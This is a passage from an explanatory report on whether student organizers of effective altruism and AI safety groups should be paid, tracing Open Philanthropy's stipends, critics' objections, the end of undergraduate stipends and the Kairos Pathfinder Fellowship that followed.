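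Changing the chair and the source of the money wouldn't necessarily bring in new perspectives. A former fund manager, replying to Bergal's *Reflections*, was sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision, and wanted EA Funds to recruit more widely. The separation also came late for the organizers, since Bergal planned to leave by the end of October 2023, and by then the fund had awarded or was about to award all eight grants in its record that involved organizing.

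## Should student organizers be paid?

Paying student organizers probably gets more work out of them, but there is little evidence on whether the extra work is worth the cost. The case for paying is strongest for students who would otherwise need another job. Open Philanthropy stopped offering new stipends to undergraduates at the end of 2024, mainly because of how the payments looked to other students.

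Most critics discussed paid organizing in general or Open Philanthropy's programme, not the few LTFF grants. Many had effective altruism groups in mind, and their arguments apply only partly to AI safety groups. Claire Zabel pointed out that an AI safety group doesn't imply that its spending is the best possible use of money.

The most widely quoted figure in the debate, pay of up to $80,000 a year for undergraduate leaders, is misleading. It appeared in Nitasha Tiku's Washington Post report, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied in a comment on Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023) that this was the rate for a student who took a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city. Most organizers got much less. Even at that rate, about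 $40 an hour, a student organizing for 15 hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have earned $18,000.

### Attracting people who want the money

Zabel raised this objection to Open Philanthropy's own programme when Bergal and Zabel announced it. In principle, Zabel was willing to fund someone who only wanted the money if the work was good. But it is hard to measure what a group achieves, and Open Philanthropy had little time to check, so it had to rely on organizers who shared its goals. Zabel thought other organizers would be more likely to leave suddenly for a better offer, or to start using the group for some other purpose.

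Low pay also puts people off. Zabel had heard many stories of promising people who lost motivation after a low offer, some of whom went on to do work that Open Philanthropy thought less valuable. In Ben West's experience of hiring, candidates were more likely to ask why such an important job didn't pay more than to ask why it paid so much. These are anecdotes, and West's candidates were applying for jobs, not running student clubs.

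This objection probably depends on the rate of pay. A student who only wanted money could earn an ordinary campus wage in an easier job than running a reading group, but would find it much harder to earn $40 an hour in one.

### Making other students suspicious

George Rosenfeld reported in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022) that he answered objections to effective altruists' spending more often than objections to their ideas. Some of the complaints about spending came from committed group members, and one came from a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. Rosenfeld wrote about flights, retreats and free dinners as well as pay, and thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile.

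In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), Dave Banerjee described the pay for running Columbia University's effective altruism group as "an outrageous amount of money". Banerjee had just resigned after a year as the group's president. Other students at Columbia ran their clubs as volunteers, and Banerjee was sure that the campus newspaper would publish a hostile article if it found out about the pay.

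Some readers of Rosenfeld's post had the opposite reaction to spending. One, posting as evhub, had taken the movement's early reluctance to pay for things like student groups as a sign that its members weren't serious about their ideals. Ryan Carey added that a movement with a frugal past attracts frugal people, who may overestimate how many outsiders share their discomfort with spending.

However, organizers' own reports mostly support Rosenfeld and Banerjee. Eli Rose's *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (2024) summarizes a survey of organizers Open Philanthropy had funded. Organizers often said that people on campus had a mildly to moderately negative view of stipends, or that they avoided mentioning the money because they expected a bad reaction. The survey didn't ask other students, so some of this could be the organizers' own embarrassment. But feeling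 the need to hide a stipend from friends is a problem for an organizer even if the friends wouldn't have minded.

In 2022 Zabel preferred to explain unusual spending rather than avoid it for fear of disapproval. That is a reasonable policy for a foundation, but on campus the students receiving the money had to explain it.

### Tying organizers to the funder's conclusions

Rosenfeld also worried that money would affect organizers' judgement of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a moral priority. Rosenfeld doubted that a curious first-year student would spend much time looking for flaws in the idea after learning that starting a group brings pay, flights and conferences. Several organizers Rosenfeld had spoken to weren't convinced of longtermism but pursued the money anyway.

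Another former organizer, commenting on Banerjee's post, felt certain they could get money from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) by pretending to prioritize AI safety, but had refused to do so. The organizer was guessing what CEA would fund, but students may act on such guesses even when they are wrong. Another commenter thought that pay could influence students' views without any dishonesty, because people paid to promote a view may gradually adopt it to avoid the discomfort of arguing for something they doubt. The commenter therefore preferred to pay students too little rather than too much.

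Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with university groups, replied that CEA tested applicants on the arguments against their views. It most often turned groups down because the organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them. This test should screen out students who are only repeating what they've heard, but it wouldn't screen out someone who has learned the counterarguments and also knows which side the funder is on.

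### Rewarding recruitment over careful thought

Oliver Habryka described a related conflict in the LTFF's April 2023 payout report (Bergal et al.) when explaining a $22,000 grant to Skyler Crossman for meetups of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Habryka feared that effective altruist funders would be paying organizers to produce as much talent as possible for the funders' priorities, while members came to learn interesting things and meet people like themselves. He thought this might give organizers reasons to deceive members and prevent healthy local communities from forming. He hadn't resolved the problem, but made the grant because it was fairly small.

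Habryka was not writing about student groups, so applying his argument to them extends it, and it fits some groups better than others. Anyone who joins an AI safety group knows what the organizers care about, but a student who comes to learn some machine learning may not know that the funder hopes they will change careers.

Banerjee's account of Columbia shows how this can happen. At the end of an introductory fellowship, Banerjee asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Banerjee encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. Neither of the two had a background in AI, and Banerjee later regretted not helping them examine their reasoning first.

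One reader replied that nobody has to study climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. Another didn't think two out of five was much evidence of groupthink. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, was more sympathetic. He suggested that this happens because local groups want to succeed, and it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

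Organizers can feel pressure to recruit whether or not they are paid. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critique that influenced Banerjee, describes the basic aim of community building as producing more highly engaged effective altruists, and a volunteer can pursue that as eagerly as a paid organizer. Banerjee organized a retreat partly because good community builders were supposed to, and felt like a failure when it converted nobody. Pay would increase the pressure if a funder renewed stipends according to the number of recruits, but Bergal's published criteria had no such target and favoured small groups with serious discussions.

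### Buying work that volunteers would do

Banerjee also doubted that the money changed much. Most organizers Banerjee knew of came from wealthy families, and being paid hadn't made Banerjee take the role more seriously. Banerjee proposed paying only students in financial need or, if Open Philanthropy's survey showed that stipends helped somewhat, cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

Zabel based the argument for higher pay on the large differences between groups. A median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. Zabel was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a very strong group five percentage points more likely, leaving aside the other risks.

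For one organizer working 15 hours a week over 30 weeks, the raise costs $6,750 a year. If it increased the chance of a very strong group by five percentage points, a funder would have to give it to 20 organizers, for a total of $135,000, to get one more such group for a year, on average. That might be a good price if several members go on to important research careers that they would otherwise have missed. But the five-point figure is hypothetical. Zabel wasn't sure that higher pay would have this effect, and called raising pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

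David T, commenting on Rose's post, pointed out that paid organizers can do more work than volunteers without being good value. Suppose a student would organize for six hours a week unpaid but does ten hours at $24 an hour. The funder pays $240 for four extra hours, or $60 for each one. If the student wouldn't have organized at all without the stipend, each extra hour costs only $24. The value of a stipend therefore depends heavily on how much the student would have organized unpaid.

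### What pay makes possible

The best argument for stipends is that some students can't afford to work for nothing. Running a group can help someone get a job or a research grant later, so relying on volunteers favors students whose families support them. Jason, a commenter on Rose's post, thought this was especially harmful in a field where jobs are so competitive. Benjamin Todd had similarly argued, in reply to Rosenfeld, that a culture of frugality filters out people from low-income backgrounds or with dependents.

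Pay can also let organizers spend less time on other jobs. McCurdy had several part-time jobs at university, and a stipend let McCurdy spend that time on the group instead. In the last semester, McCurdy no longer needed the money and declined it.

Jason suggested limiting stipends to organizers in need and capping them at the usual student wage on each campus. A funder could check whether someone receives need-based financial aid or is giving up a paid student job to organize. McCurdy was sympathetic but had found need hard to track, so CEA gave stipends only to organizers who asked for them. This is simpler and less intrusive, but it relies on wealthier students not asking.

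A stipend can make organizers more accountable, but only if the funder sets it up that way. CEA held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that organizers had met its requirements. Open Philanthropy generally paid its stipends as lump-sum grants and didn't treat recipients as employees or contractors, which gave it less control after paying them.

Another, simpler argument for paying organizers is fairness. Zabel described organizers who had to master difficult subjects, lead discussions with very bright people, mentor and manage other students, and run large events, often with no manager or mentor of their own. Many students do demanding club work unpaid, but few do it for a foundation that considers the results highly valuable.

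### Evidence on groups and evidence on pay

There is some evidence that student groups influence careers. In a survey, Open Philanthropy asked people working on the projects it prioritized most to divide up the credit for being on their current path. Of the credit they gave to sources connected with effective altruism, 6 to 7% went to effective altruism groups, and two-thirds to three-quarters of that went to student groups. Student groups therefore received about 4 to 5%. That average share is modest, but Zabel reported that a fairly large fraction of people gave a lot of credit to a group from their university days.

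Such surveys rely on people's memories of what influenced them, and they miss anyone whom a bad group drove away. They also can't show how many respondents would have found the field anyway. Zabel's figures cover effective altruism groups, and in 2022 there were few AI safety groups to compare them with. The Anchorage Daily News reported that 100 students had completed the Stanford AI safety group's discussion courses by mid-2023, but that doesn't show what they did next.

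The evidence on pay is weaker. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organizers said on average that stipends increased their motivation, their effectiveness and the hours they worked. Some couldn't have organized without one. Rose called the overall effect substantive but not enormous. This counts against Banerjee's view that pay made little difference, although people who receive stipends have a reason to say they help. Rose didn't give the sample size or the number of extra hours, and the surveys had no comparison group of unpaid organizers.

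No funder seems to have published figures on how groups did before and after pay changed. In 2025, undergraduates lost access to new stipends while graduate students kept it, so a funder with attendance and career data could compare how undergraduate-led and graduate-led groups did before and after that change. The two kinds of group differ in other ways, but the comparison would still be more informative than asking organizers what they thought of being paid.

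### The end of undergraduate stipends

Open Philanthropy announced in December 2024 that it would stop accepting new stipend applications from undergraduates at the end of the month. It continued to pay for food, retreats and other group expenses. Rose called the decision difficult and thought other funders might reasonably disagree.

The main reason was that organizers were already asking students to consider unusual ideas, and Rose didn't want them to have to defend their pay as well. Undergraduates in other fields seldom received stipends for organizing part-time. Graduate students kept theirs because paying them is less unusual and their time is generally worth more. Rose had overlooked this distinction in the original announcement and corrected the mistake in January 2025.

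The decision supports the objection that pay makes other students suspicious much more than it supports the other objections. Rose didn't report that stipends had attracted mercenary organizers or discouraged disagreement, and Open Philanthropy still thought highly of student groups. Its surveys also gave some support for paying organizers.

Habryka objected in the comments that a funder wastes money when it makes less effective grants to look frugal. He thought organizers would now have more to explain, because their club's own principles implied that they should be paid. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that Open Philanthropy hadn't abandoned cost-effectiveness, since it had taken the harm to reputation into account. He seems right, because a student group exists largely to attract students, and a stipend that puts them off is worth less even if the organizer works longer hours.

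Rose did not explain why Open Philanthropy ended the stipends instead of lowering them or limiting them to students in need. A smaller, need-based stipend would have been easier to defend on campus and would still have addressed the strongest argument for paying organizers.

Open Philanthropy also returned effective altruism groups to CEA, which had more contact with organizers and could give them more help. AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy for another seven months. CEA was still considering whether to pay organizers in future (CEA 2024).

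### Kairos and Pathfinder

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 to bring more people into the field. Open Philanthropy thought organizers needed more active support than a foundation could give. The new Pathfinder Fellowship combined Open Philanthropy's funding with Kairos's existing mentoring scheme, and Kairos expected to fund groups at similar levels.

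| | Open Philanthropy to 2024 | Open Philanthropy in early 2025 | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate organizers in the US | $21–27 an hour | No new stipends | No stipend |
| Graduate organizers in the US | $25–32 an hour | $25–32 an hour | Stipend for some applicants |
| Group expenses | About $7,500 in a 2023 example that Gertler called typical | Commonly $2,000–10,000 a year | $500 to start, then an agreed budget |

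Groups without their own legal entity get a card with a spending limit instead of a payment into an organizer's bank account. This makes the money easier to track and simplifies organizers' taxes. Mentors help new fellows draft a budget. Experienced organizers can apply for funding without mentorship through Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants* and get an answer within a month.

The rules on pay were the same in the summer of 2026. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) lists money for group activities, such as computing power and pizza, and stipends for graduate students only. Undergraduates still get mentoring, career advice and contact with other organizers.

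Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026). This shows that many students will organize under these terms, but it doesn't rule out that stipends made a difference, because Pathfinder inherited groups from Open Philanthropy and interest in AI safety was rising quickly. Applications to SPAR, Kairos's research mentoring programme, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months.

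Kairos also found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants' current jobs, and staff checked each result. Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the people had no contact with any other AI safety programme. The total covers SPAR and other programmes as well as Pathfinder, so the number who came through student groups could be much smaller.

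Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has since given Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos plans to use some of it to start groups at more top universities and to fund regional organizers who each serve several groups. It is also hiring staff to support student organizers, at base salaries from $105,000. Few students would find it odd that a charity pays its staff, so paying staff avoids most of the trouble that stipends caused on campus. But it does much less to help undergraduates who have to choose between running a group and taking a paid job.
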